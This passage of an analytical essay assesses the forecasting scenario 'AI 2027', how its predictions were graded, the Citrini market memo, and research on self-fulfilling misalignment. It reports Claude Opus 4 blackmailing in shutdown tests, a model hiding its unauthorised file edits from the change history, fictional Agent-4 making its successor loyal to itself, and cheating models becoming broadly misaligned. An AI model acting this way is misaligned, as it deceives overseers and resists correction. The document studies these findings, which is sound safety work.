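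Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI companies' claims, complained in 2025 that people were mistaking a work of fiction for science. He has good grounds, because the conjunction rule makes a plot with dozens of steps very unlikely to come true exactly. But the background papers can be right or wrong whether or not the plot comes true, so a critic has to answer them separately.

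The linguist Emily Bender called AI 2027 fan fiction posing as policy advice. She has argued for years that language models string words together without understanding them, and on that view Agent-4, an advanced AI in the scenario, is fantasy. But what these systems can do matters to governments whether or not they understand language. By April 2026, one of them had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software.

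In replies to readers on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo answered the charge that the whole subject is science fiction. He wrote that critics had been saying this for decades, but that it was getting harder to say seriously now that the world's biggest technology companies say openly that they will build superintelligence and the most-cited AI scientists say it could kill everyone. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the subject silly, but it doesn't defend any particular chapter of a scenario, since people can agree that a danger is real and still disagree about how it would unfold.

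In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in "AI 2027" and that his forecast was now around 2030. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, replied that authors who call something "AI 2027" and change the date within months should change the name too, or at least publish a correction bigger than a footnote.

The authors answered that 2027 had never been their median estimate. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, meaning he thought AI of this kind was as likely to arrive before then as after, and Lifland's was later still. They had set the story in 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, which can be earlier than the median. For example, if 2027 has a 20% chance, all earlier years have 10% combined, and each later year has less than 20%, then 2027 is the most likely year even though there is a 70% chance that the event comes later.

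The explanation is sound, but Krishnan still has a point about communication. People who don't read the rest of a forecast still see its title, and one of Kokotajlo's readers told him that the number had become his claim to fame.

The dates then moved again. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a review by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an AI that outperforms the best programmers had slipped to late 2029, and Lifland's to early 2032. In April both moved about a year and a half earlier, partly because METR, a group that tests AI systems, found that the length of the programming tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months, not every five and a half as the two had assumed. Forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes, but an official who had become less concerned in November because of the new dates would have had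 to reconsider by spring.

### How the authors graded the first year

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each number in the story by how fast reality was moving compared with the plot. A score of 1 means that reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. The project sorted the predictions into categories and combined the category scores in several ways, which gave results between 0.58 and 0.66. It summarised this as about 65% of the predicted pace.

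The categories affect the score because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, most of which was growing roughly on schedule. A simple average of all 15 would have been 75%. The authors thought this gave computing power too much weight, since they are less sure what a given amount of it will achieve than how much there will be. Their choice of weighting lowered their own score, which is some reason to trust it.

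In a later note, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that preliminary data up to July 2026 pointed to about 75%. The match with the February average is a coincidence.

The story places the leap from automated programming to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 would take about 32 months, so the leap would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to late 2028. Both estimates assume that everything continues at the same fraction of the story's pace. In February the authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and put the leap between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

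| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

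The clearest miss was the SWE-bench result. The best score was 72% when the authors made the prediction, and they expected it to rise by 13 percentage points, but it rose by 2.5. They also predicted that AI would speed up AI research more than it did, mostly because, as they later decided, they had overestimated how much it was already speeding it up in early 2025.

The score for AI progress on long tasks depends on which prediction is graded. METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and then finds the length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model that fits the story. But the graph they published in 2025 contained an error, and progress was 0.66 times as fast as its curve predicted. Because readers in 2025 could see only the graph, 0.66 is the right score for the warning officials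 received, while 1.04 is a better measure of the authors' reasoning.

The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule, though these are less precise than the numerical ones. For example, the story has advertisements for AI assistants that order a burrito, and the authors counted a demonstration in which an assistant booked a trip as a match. They acknowledged that some passages described things that were already true in April 2025. They also noted a possible miss: the story has no incidents in 2025 as extreme as the chatbot outbursts of 2023 and 2024, but in July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The authors could not decide how much users had provoked it.

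A sound evaluation would need someone independent to decide these outcomes, and this one had nobody in that role. The authors did publish a spreadsheet with every numerical prediction and result, so a sceptic can redo the calculations.

### Other graders

An independent tracker follows 53 predictions from the story. In spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. The person who runs it combines the first three groups to report a score of 27 out of 53, or 51%. Leaving out the untestable predictions raises the score to 61%, and leaving out the emerging ones too raises it to 87%. All three figures are correct, so supporters and critics can each cite an accurate figure that favors their view. The tracker also uses the authors' own grades as a reference point, so agreement between the two is weaker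 confirmation than it looks.

In the tracker, many of the predicted developments in benchmarks and computing power were behind schedule, while some in security and politics were ahead. FutureSearch noticed the same pattern. In the story, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to write code, and in January 2027 OpenBrain keeps a dangerous model to itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found the thousands of flaws. Its testers said these abilities had come from general improvements in coding and reasoning. The company gave access to about 40 organisations and did not release the model to the public.

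Other parallels are looser. In the story, officials sideline "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027. FutureSearch compares this to the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of its terms. But the story's targets are individuals, while the Pentagon targeted a whole company, which sued and won at least the initial ruling, in which a judge blocked the decision. Both events involve safety, but only a reader who already believes the story will see a prediction come true.

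FutureSearch concedes that it can't measure how many details of a story were right. It also isn't an outside judge, since its forecasters helped write the paper on timelines, where they were the most cautious contributors. After finding the parallels "scarily close", they moved their estimate only from 2032 to 2031. Such a small change was probably sensible, because a striking resemblance is easy to find in a long text. They also noted that China, which has a leading part in the story, had been surprisingly quiet.

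Kokotajlo wrote an earlier story of this kind, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. It describes the following five years one at a time. *AI 2027* cites it as a success overall, though one that got many things wrong, and credits it with foreseeing AIs that reason step by step in writing, systems that improve by spending longer on each answer, American restrictions on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. These were good predictions, given that the story was written more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

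The successful predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 story were also picked out afterwards, and the story had misses too. Kokotajlo expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero had already reached the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also wrote at length about AI-driven propaganda and censorship dividing the internet into ideological territories, and the internet of 2026 is not divided that way. He seems to have been better at foreseeing what engineers would build than what societies would do with it. The story also helped make him well known, so citing his record means picking an author after seeing the results. *AI 2027* is the better test because people were watching from the start.

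### Forecasts without a plot

A score of 65% for a story could be impressive or poor, depending on how other people's forecasts did over the same period. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people made numerical forecasts for the end of 2025 without being asked for a story. Most were early in their careers, half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Their outlook resembled that of *AI 2027*.

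The forecasters' median predictions for AI benchmarks were good. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. On a hacking test they expected 62% and the result was 82%. On SWE-bench Verified they expected 88% and the result was 81%. *AI 2027* also overestimated that score, by a wider margin. This suggests that the story's worst miss came from a belief common among such forecasters and had little to do with the demands of a plot.

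The survey did much worse on revenue. Its median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the real figure was $30.4 billion. In *AI 2027*, the leading company alone had $18 billion. *AI 2027* drew on newer information, since many people answered the survey some months earlier and the survey's starting figure for revenue was already out of date. Even so, having a plot may have helped. A writer who has decided that companies will use AI agents every day has to estimate what those companies will pay for them, whereas many of the survey's forecasters multiplied last year's revenue by two or three. The AI Futures Project helped to produce both the survey and the review, so neither is an outside check on it.

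Benjamin Todd covered a longer period and more kinds of forecaster in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Over 18 months, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

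By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, so at least one of them must have reached $50 billion. That is close to the $55 billion that *AI 2027* gives its leading company for 2026.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, while most conventional forecasts predicted slower progress. Which was closer overall can't be determined, because they answered different questions. But an official in April 2025 who dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction and trusted the superforecasters would have been badly surprised by the following year. Critics are right that a story is a poor form for a forecast, but in this case the forecasters who used a better form had less accurate beliefs.

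### Why the grades don't reach the ending

*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which AI kills almost everyone and one in which people stay in control. Every prediction graded so far, including those about 2025, revenue and the SWE-bench score, comes from the part before the story splits. Both endings share that part, so the grades aren't evidence for one over the other.

*Slopworld 2035*, a story by a sceptic, is a more distant example of the same point. It also ends in ruin, but because hype, greed and overconfidence lead people to hand over power to AI that is stupider than they are. The author says this probably won't happen. Large revenues and eager customers in 2025 would fit this story too.

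It can still matter when a story's early predictions score well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official gives a 30% chance that AI will progress about as fast as in the story, a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The total risk is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.02, or 7.4%. If the early predictions score well and the official raises the first figure to 60%, the total rises to 12.8%, which could justify a larger budget for the problem. But the 20% is still the official's original guess, and the authors and their critics mostly disagree about that number.

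Evidence about the 20% has to come from how AI systems behave. In one test, researchers told Mythos Preview to break out of a restricted environment, and it did, then emailed one of them. This shows that it could escape, but it was following instructions. In a second test, which is closer to the plot, the system found a way to edit files it was not supposed to change, then hid the edits from the change history without being asked. This is a kind of misalignment, though it falls far short of Agent-4's. An official could reasonably treat it either as the first step towards the story's ending or as a fault that engineers will fix.

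A fair test of the later chapters would need a list, made in advance, of signs that distinguish the two endings, such as whether safety staff can detect hidden goals in a system and whether their company stops using it when they do. Even then, no one could score the last step, human extinction, because no one would be alive to do it.

### Companies rehearsing "the day after"

AI companies also write scenarios that the public doesn't see. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were preparing for the political reaction to a disaster. They thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable,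 and Anthropic declined to comment.

Sean Lawson, who studies how Americans talk about cybersecurity, writes in *The Day After 2* (2026) that such warnings follow a script that goes back thirty years. In it, experts say that a catastrophe is coming, that the public will panic, and that Washington will act only afterwards unless fear of the scenario moves it first. Journalists then report the experts' worry as evidence of the threat. Lawson regards the exercises as marketing aimed at Congress, a form of "useful fiction" in which legislators hear what the companies want them to hear.

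The "Day After" method is named after *The Day After*, the film that Reagan watched in 1983. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had helped to invent the modern war game, developed the method in the 1990s. Participants deal with an imagined crisis as it happens, then with its aftermath, and then return to the present to decide what the government should do now. A 1996 RAND study used a crisis in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson points out that the United States is now at war with Iran and that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

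Lawson's earlier research supports the argument more strongly than one war can. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), he compared such scenarios with the history of real disasters, including blackouts and the bombing of cities. People seldom panicked, most helped each other and improvised, and societies did not collapse when their infrastructure failed. If the same is true of cyberattacks, even a scenario that describes the attack correctly is wrong about the aftermath, which is the part a "day after" exercise rehearses.

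The thirty years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives 1 in 32, or about 3%, for the year after 30 uneventful ones. That is far below what the industry insiders seem to believe. But the rule applies only if conditions stay the same, and the insiders think AI has changed them. The estimate also depends on whether events like NotPetya count as catastrophes. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and did damage that the White House put at $10 billion.

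Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency with no AI products to sell, provides a better check. On 3 November 2026 its head, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, so Horne's warning partly described an increase that had already begun.

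The details partly support Lawson and partly support the companies. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, their tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. This is nothing like a nationwide blackout. But the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more thorough, which makes a thirty-year record less reliable as a guide. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from the start of December, warns that the progress of AI models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Lawson is probably right about the style of the companies' warnings but too quick to infer from it that the threat is hype.

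The executives' motives are mixed. Curi found that their planning consisted mainly of "racing to educate members of Congress", because they want to influence the laws that will follow a disaster. This fits Lawson's account well. But they also expect the public to blame them, and a firm that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to choose a story in which it is the villain.

A week of failures in November 2026 shows how hard it will be to grade these predictions. Microsoft's office services went down around the world. Edwards (2026) reports in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* that about 12,000 flights were cancelled on one day after a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration, and that customers of several of the largest American banks reported outages. The Secretary of Homeland Security suggested that AI might be behind it. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Washington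 just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* that the director of national intelligence then told Congress these were separate failures caused by maintenance and technical changes. The director linked one outage, at the National Security Agency, to the rush to repair newly discovered software flaws. AI has been finding such flaws faster than anyone can safely fix them.

The November failures could count as an early hit for the insiders, since people lost access to their banks and AI may have been involved. But the predicted cyberattack never came, so anyone grading the
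forecast on its cause would call it a miss. The period they named doesn't begin until April 2027, and the standard for success would have to be written down before then. A bank that had practised working without its computers would have coped with the November failures and would also cope with an attack, while better defences against hackers alone would not have helped that week.

### Testing a policy against a story

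AI stories can be used to test plans, whether or not the stories come true. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an essay from October 2025, proposes that anyone with a policy for advanced AI should write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each government and company is acting as its interests suggest. If no such story works, the policy is in trouble, but finding one that does is only a first test.

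One of the essay's examples is the advice to "beat China" in a race to advanced AI. A writer who tries to continue the story has to say what the United States does with a lead of perhaps a year. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, sell China access, or enjoy the economic growth until China catches up, and the slogan gives no basis for choosing among these options. Another example is retraining, which worked after earlier waves of automation because displaced workers could move to other jobs. In a story where AI can learn those jobs too, there is no obvious work for them to move to.

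The authors also report applying the method to their own plan, which was for the United States and China to agree to pause before AI could outperform the best programmers. When they wrote the scene, they saw that neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the technology for checking did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and it became a higher priority in their actual proposals. The result is small and only they can vouch for it, but a ministry's log of decisions ought to contain entries like this. The lesson, like the one from Clarke's Learjet exercise, also holds outside the story, because almost any agreement between rivals about AI will need a way to catch cheating.

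Their example about legal liability is less convincing. They take the world of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent and unsure of Agent-4, add a law that makes AI companies pay for harm, and find that the law makes no difference. But this result depends entirely on the plot. In a story where the danger is criminals misusing a product, courts survive long enough to punish a careless company, and the law might work well. They accept this, and suggest that supporters of a modest policy write the story in which it matters, then ask how likely that story is and how far they had to twist the plot. The test then requires a probability after all, which is hard to judge.

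They name anchoring on one scenario as perhaps the biggest risk of the method. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) likewise warns that planners are more likely to anchor on a first estimate when they work from a single scenario. *AI 2027* especially carries this risk because it is famous. A critic testing a law will probably use OpenBrain and Agent-4 simply because they are familiar, and if the law fails there, the critic may reject it without trying another scenario.

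*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, combines six major uncertainties to produce five contrasting stories. It leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can add a policy to each story and see what changes. This reduces the risk that writers will shape a story to make a favoured policy succeed. All five stories could still share a blind spot, because one office chose the uncertainties.

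Readers found two further weaknesses in scenario scrutiny. One objected that a story in which everybody behaves sensibly is unrealistic, because leaders often act against their country's interests out of pride or on a whim. Kokotajlo replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that a plan may rely on such behaviour as long as its author says so and gives a reason to expect it. The other reader observed that every story contains unstated assumptions about who has the authority to act. For example, a character may halt a dangerous AI project when perhaps nobody in reality has the power to do so. Officials can check this more easily than anything else in the story by asking a lawyer which statute gives the character that power.

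## Stories about AI that moved markets and changed AI models

A published scenario can change the future it describes. Historians can only estimate how much of the hostility in arms races came from novels. The effects of AI stories on markets and on AI models are easier to measure, because share prices respond within hours and researchers can train the same kind of model with and without particular texts.

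### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the American investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, based on a question from Alap Shah, a friend of the firm. It is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, unemployment in the United States has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

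In Citrini Research's story, AI coding tools become good enough for companies to build software they used to rent. Software firms lose revenue, dismiss staff and spend the savings on more AI. Other employers of office workers do the same. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. People like her spend less, so the companies that sell to them cut jobs too. Citrini calls this a feedback loop "with no natural brake". AI shopping agents also compare every price. The delivery company DoorDash loses customers who used it out of habit, and card companies lose their fees. Software firms default on their loans, the losses reach life insurers, and by the end investors doubt whether even well-paid borrowers can keep paying their mortgages.

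The preface describes the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction" and expresses the hope that it will leave readers better prepared. The rest looks more like a record of events, with real companies, figures for how far their shares fell, and invented headlines attributed to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times.

### What fell the next day

On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.0%. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which covers 30 large companies, fell 1.7%, or about 822 points. Several companies in the memo fell much further. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) lists falls of 7.2% for American Express, 8.8% for the card issuer Capital One and 8.9% for the investment firm KKR. DoorDash and Blackstone, another investment firm, each lost more than 8%, according to TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About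 AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

But investors had other news to worry about. President Trump had raised a global tariff from 10% to 15% on Saturday and threatened more tariffs on Monday morning. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), an Associated Press report, attributed the day's losses to tariffs and to continued selling of companies that AI might undercut, and did not mention the memo. That selling had begun before the memo appeared. Ten days earlier, on 12 February, the S&P 500 had lost 1.6% for much the same reason, according to *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026).

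Other news also affected some of the companies whose shares fell most. IBM fell 13.1% after news that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could help to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old computer language. The security company CrowdStrike fell 9.8% as investors reacted to a new Anthropic tool that looks for flaws in software. IBM's fall matters for the headlines about the Dow because the index adds up share prices, so IBM's loss of about $34 a share lowered it more than American Express's loss of about $25.

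The best evidence that the memo had an effect is which stocks fell. A tariff doesn't explain a rush to sell a food delivery company. Briefing.com attributed the falls in card companies to a fear that AI would reduce spending by people with high incomes, which is the memo's argument about American Express. Sosnick (2026), of the brokerage Interactive Brokers, reported at midday that people were calling the memo the proximate cause. He also noticed that the S&P 500 had opened roughly flat and briefly risen, although the 7,000-word memo had been public since Sunday.

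A proper study would compare companies in the memo with similar ones outside it. KKR, which appears in the memo, fell 8.9%, while Ares Management, a similar firm that is not part of the memo's account of private lending, fell 7.0%. Being named might explain the gap of about two percentage points, but one pair of companies can't establish that. The comparison would also miss part of the memo's effect, since an argument about private lending could frighten investors in both companies. According to the Financial Times, as quoted in Fortune (2026), the market was expensive and "looking for an excuse to fall". If so, the memo had more influence on which shares investors sold that Monday than on whether they sold.

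### The rebuttal

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply within days. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the firm's case, which starts with jobs. Advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and the share of people using generative AI at work every day was stable. These figures are evidence against the memo's opening, in which AI starts causing layoffs in early 2026, but much weaker evidence against a recession that begins in 2027.

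Citadel also argued that the loop would slow down. Companies usually adopt a new technology slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer are left to adopt it. Replacing office workers on the memo's scale would take vastly more computing power than companies use now. That demand would raise the price of computing, and employers would keep people for any task where the computing cost more than their labor.

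Citadel's third objection is about where the money goes. If AI makes production cheaper, companies either lower their prices, which leaves customers with more to spend, or make larger profits, which owners can spend, invest or pay tax on. Citrini Research writes of "Ghost GDP", output that never circulates through the consumer economy. Citadel argued that total demand would collapse in this way only if wages collapsed and owners spent nothing.

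This is a strong reply to the claim about total demand, but workers can do badly while the total grows. Lichtenberg recounts that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky cited Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person rose while wages stagnated, a period economists call the "Engels' pause". According to *The blog post that rattled Wall Street*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had a different complaint. He thought that AI as capable as the memo's would probably lead to superintelligence, which would create much bigger problems than a recession.

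### Why a falling share price isn't a bank run

For the memo to be self-fulfilling, the layoffs and defaults would have to happen partly because people had read it. A drop in share prices isn't enough, but the memo describes how such a drop could lead to layoffs. In the story, software companies whose shares have lost 40% to 60% face angry boards, so they dismiss staff and buy AI. If the memo pushed down a real company's shares and its board responded that way, the memo would have helped to cause the layoffs it describes.

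A single bad Monday in the stock market is unlikely to lead to layoffs, because boards respond to deep and lasting falls. Citi's *CIO Weekly Bulletin* (2026) reported in August that the year's pullbacks had "stayed short" while strong earnings drove returns, which fits a brief reaction better than a spiral. But Citi was describing the whole market, and one company's shares can stay low after the index recovers. A company's board papers might provide evidence of self-fulfilment if they showed that it had planned no layoffs in February and then made some because its shares had fallen.

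Merton's bank failed because depositors withdrew money it needed. An investor who sells American Express shares to another investor takes no money out of American Express. Private lending funds are closer to Merton's case, because some of their investors can ask for their money back, and a fund that receives too many requests has to sell loans or refuse. Blue Owl, a private lending firm, had restricted withdrawals, but news of this came out the week before the memo.

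The commentator Rupak Ghose asked whether newsletters that can start a rout are now a bigger risk to market stability than AI itself. Citi's account of the year makes that worry look exaggerated. A finance ministry that commissioned a similar story would still have to be more careful than Citrini Research, because readers would assume that the government had private information about any bank the story named.

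### How a model learns what an AI is like

AI language models learn from stories less selectively than investors, who can ignore a story they find unlikely. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, it learns to predict a very large body of text, which includes many descriptions of AI systems, among them the murderous computers of science fiction. Post-training then teaches it to behave as a helpful assistant. When the model is told that it is an AI and put in a difficult position, it may do what AIs in the pretraining text usually do. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment means pursuing goals or behaving in ways that the developers did not intend.

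In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first controlled test of the idea. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the main difference was what the training text said about AI.

The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers replaced about 9% of the pretraining documents to remove most discussion of AI and of hostile artificial minds. The third learned from ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behave badly, and the fourth from ordinary text plus invented documents in which they behave well. The invented documents made up about 1% of the training text. Other AI models wrote these nearly 15 million documents as research papers, news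 articles, science fiction passages and film summaries.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. One question comes from a passage of *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. In the question, the model has to design its own successor and choose whether to make it faithful to the developers' goals or to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

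| Training text | 2,671 questions with matching invented documents | 1,503 questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones. A model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time, so a score of 51% shows no overall preference for it, even though each question in the first column had, on average, almost 2,800 matching documents in which an AI did the wrong thing. On the other questions, the bad examples made no difference. Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run of each kind, so the six-point rise could be due to chance, though the 36-point fall is unlikely to be.

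The second row of the table is the best evidence against stories that people have actually written, because the researchers removed real text. But their filter also removed news and technical writing about AI, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing science fiction and how much from removing research papers about how AI might deceive its developers.

### What later training leaves behind

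Companies don't release models straight after pretraining, so Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same post-training. They then tested the models with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary text.

After post-training, the model trained on the bad examples surprisingly behaved better than the ordinary one, though still worse than the one trained on good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train to avoid it. But the harm lasted in some versions where they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining.

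These models are much less capable than the ones companies sell. They can't use tools or carry out a long plan, so the test had to ask them to choose between two written answers, which is very different from carrying out sabotage. The post-training was simpler than a leading company's and aimed mostly at misuse by customers, so better post-training might have closed more of the gap. The good examples also did not prevent a known problem, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

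*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which models that cheated on their tasks became misaligned in other ways. When the researchers added documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad, the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The models had apparently learned from text what sort of character cheats and behaved like it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks this could get much worse once models regard themselves as superhuman AIs, because writing about such AIs is far more negative.

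### Blackmail, and where it came from

In 2025 Anthropic reported on tests that put AI models into fictional office scenarios. In the best known, the model learns from company emails that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, a May 2026 article about what the company did next. The press simplified Anthropic's explanation, as in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

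The longer article, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more careful and considers three possible explanations. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spread from training meant to improve other abilities, or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers think the third is largely right, because nearly all of the safety training at the time consisted of conversations, while in the test the model was using tools and acting on its own. In a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on the name.

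All this supports the claim that the behaviour came from pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues also write that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. They didn't test this, which would have meant training a version of Claude without the stories. Pretraining text also contains many examples of humans blackmailing each other, and the test reads like a thriller, with a guilty secret and a deadline. A model could continue that plot with blackmail even if its training text had included no stories about evil AIs.

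The evidence from their experiments on remedies is much stronger. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories in which AI characters set boundaries, cope with self-criticism and stay calm in hard conversations reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Models trained on the constitution documents continued to behave better than the others throughout reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers.

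The remedy that needed the least training data used no stories. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which an AI resists temptations like those in the test, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate dropped to about 3%. The researchers then got at least as good a result from conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, with a dataset about one twenty-eighth the size of their largest set of temptation examples.

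A model can stop blackmailing people without being trained on stories about kind AIs. This makes the success of those stories weaker evidence that evil AIs in fiction caused the blackmail, since a remedy can work without undoing the cause. The more successful remedies all include an explanation of why the good action is right.

Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test. It also says it can't rule out dangerous behaviour in situations its tests don't cover. Kutasov and colleagues used the company's own evaluations and models, mostly small and medium-sized ones, and they don't know which feature of the stories mattered. Stories about any AI that is ethical and kind might have worked as well as the ones about psychological health.

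### Choices for authors and developers

In a footnote, *AI 2027* describes authors who mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. It denies doing this and says "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". There is no reason to doubt this, but a story can frighten investors or influence models trained on it, and so help bring about the outcome it depicts, even if its writers don't want that outcome.

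Publishing less would be the simplest precaution, but one author's silence would barely change any model, and officials who might have read the warning would lose it. A 30,000-word scenario is roughly 40,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples to training data, as much text as nearly 140,000 such scenarios. This raised bad answers by six points on closely matched questions and had no effect on the others. Copies, reviews and arguments about a famous story add more text, but hardly that much.

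If every author kept quiet, the effect on models could be larger, as the results for filtered text suggest. But journalists and safety researchers would have to keep quiet too. Anthropic's report on the blackmail test is itself about an AI that blackmails people. Kutasov and colleagues used models pretrained before that report, so that they could not have learned about the test from it. If developers stopped publishing such findings, governments would have to learn about the problem some other way, possibly from an accident.

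Silence would also hinder the people who make AI safer, since describing a problem in public lets others look for it. Writing a scene about *AI 2027*'s plan for a pause revealed a gap in the plan. Tice and colleagues turned Agent-4's scheming into a test question.

Developers can protect their models without asking anyone to keep quiet, by leaving some texts out of the training data. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, filtering reduced bad answers and lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by only about one point. But adding good examples worked far better, and doing both was no better than adding the examples alone. A model trained without texts about deceptive AI may also be poor at helping people catch it. Tice and colleagues would reserve filtering for especially harmful material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could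 help a model detect when it is being watched. Writers could label such passages so that developers can find and remove them, but this works only if copies keep the label and developers respect it.

Writing more stories with good outcomes has the best experimental support, but the kind of story matters. In many of the documents that helped, an AI considers a harmful action and decides against it. A cheerful forecast doesn't show that. For example, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (Bloch, 2026) answers Citrini Research in the same memo format and puts unemployment at 3.1% in June 2028. It might calm an investor, but a forecast of low unemployment doesn't teach a model how to behave when it could misbehave without being caught.

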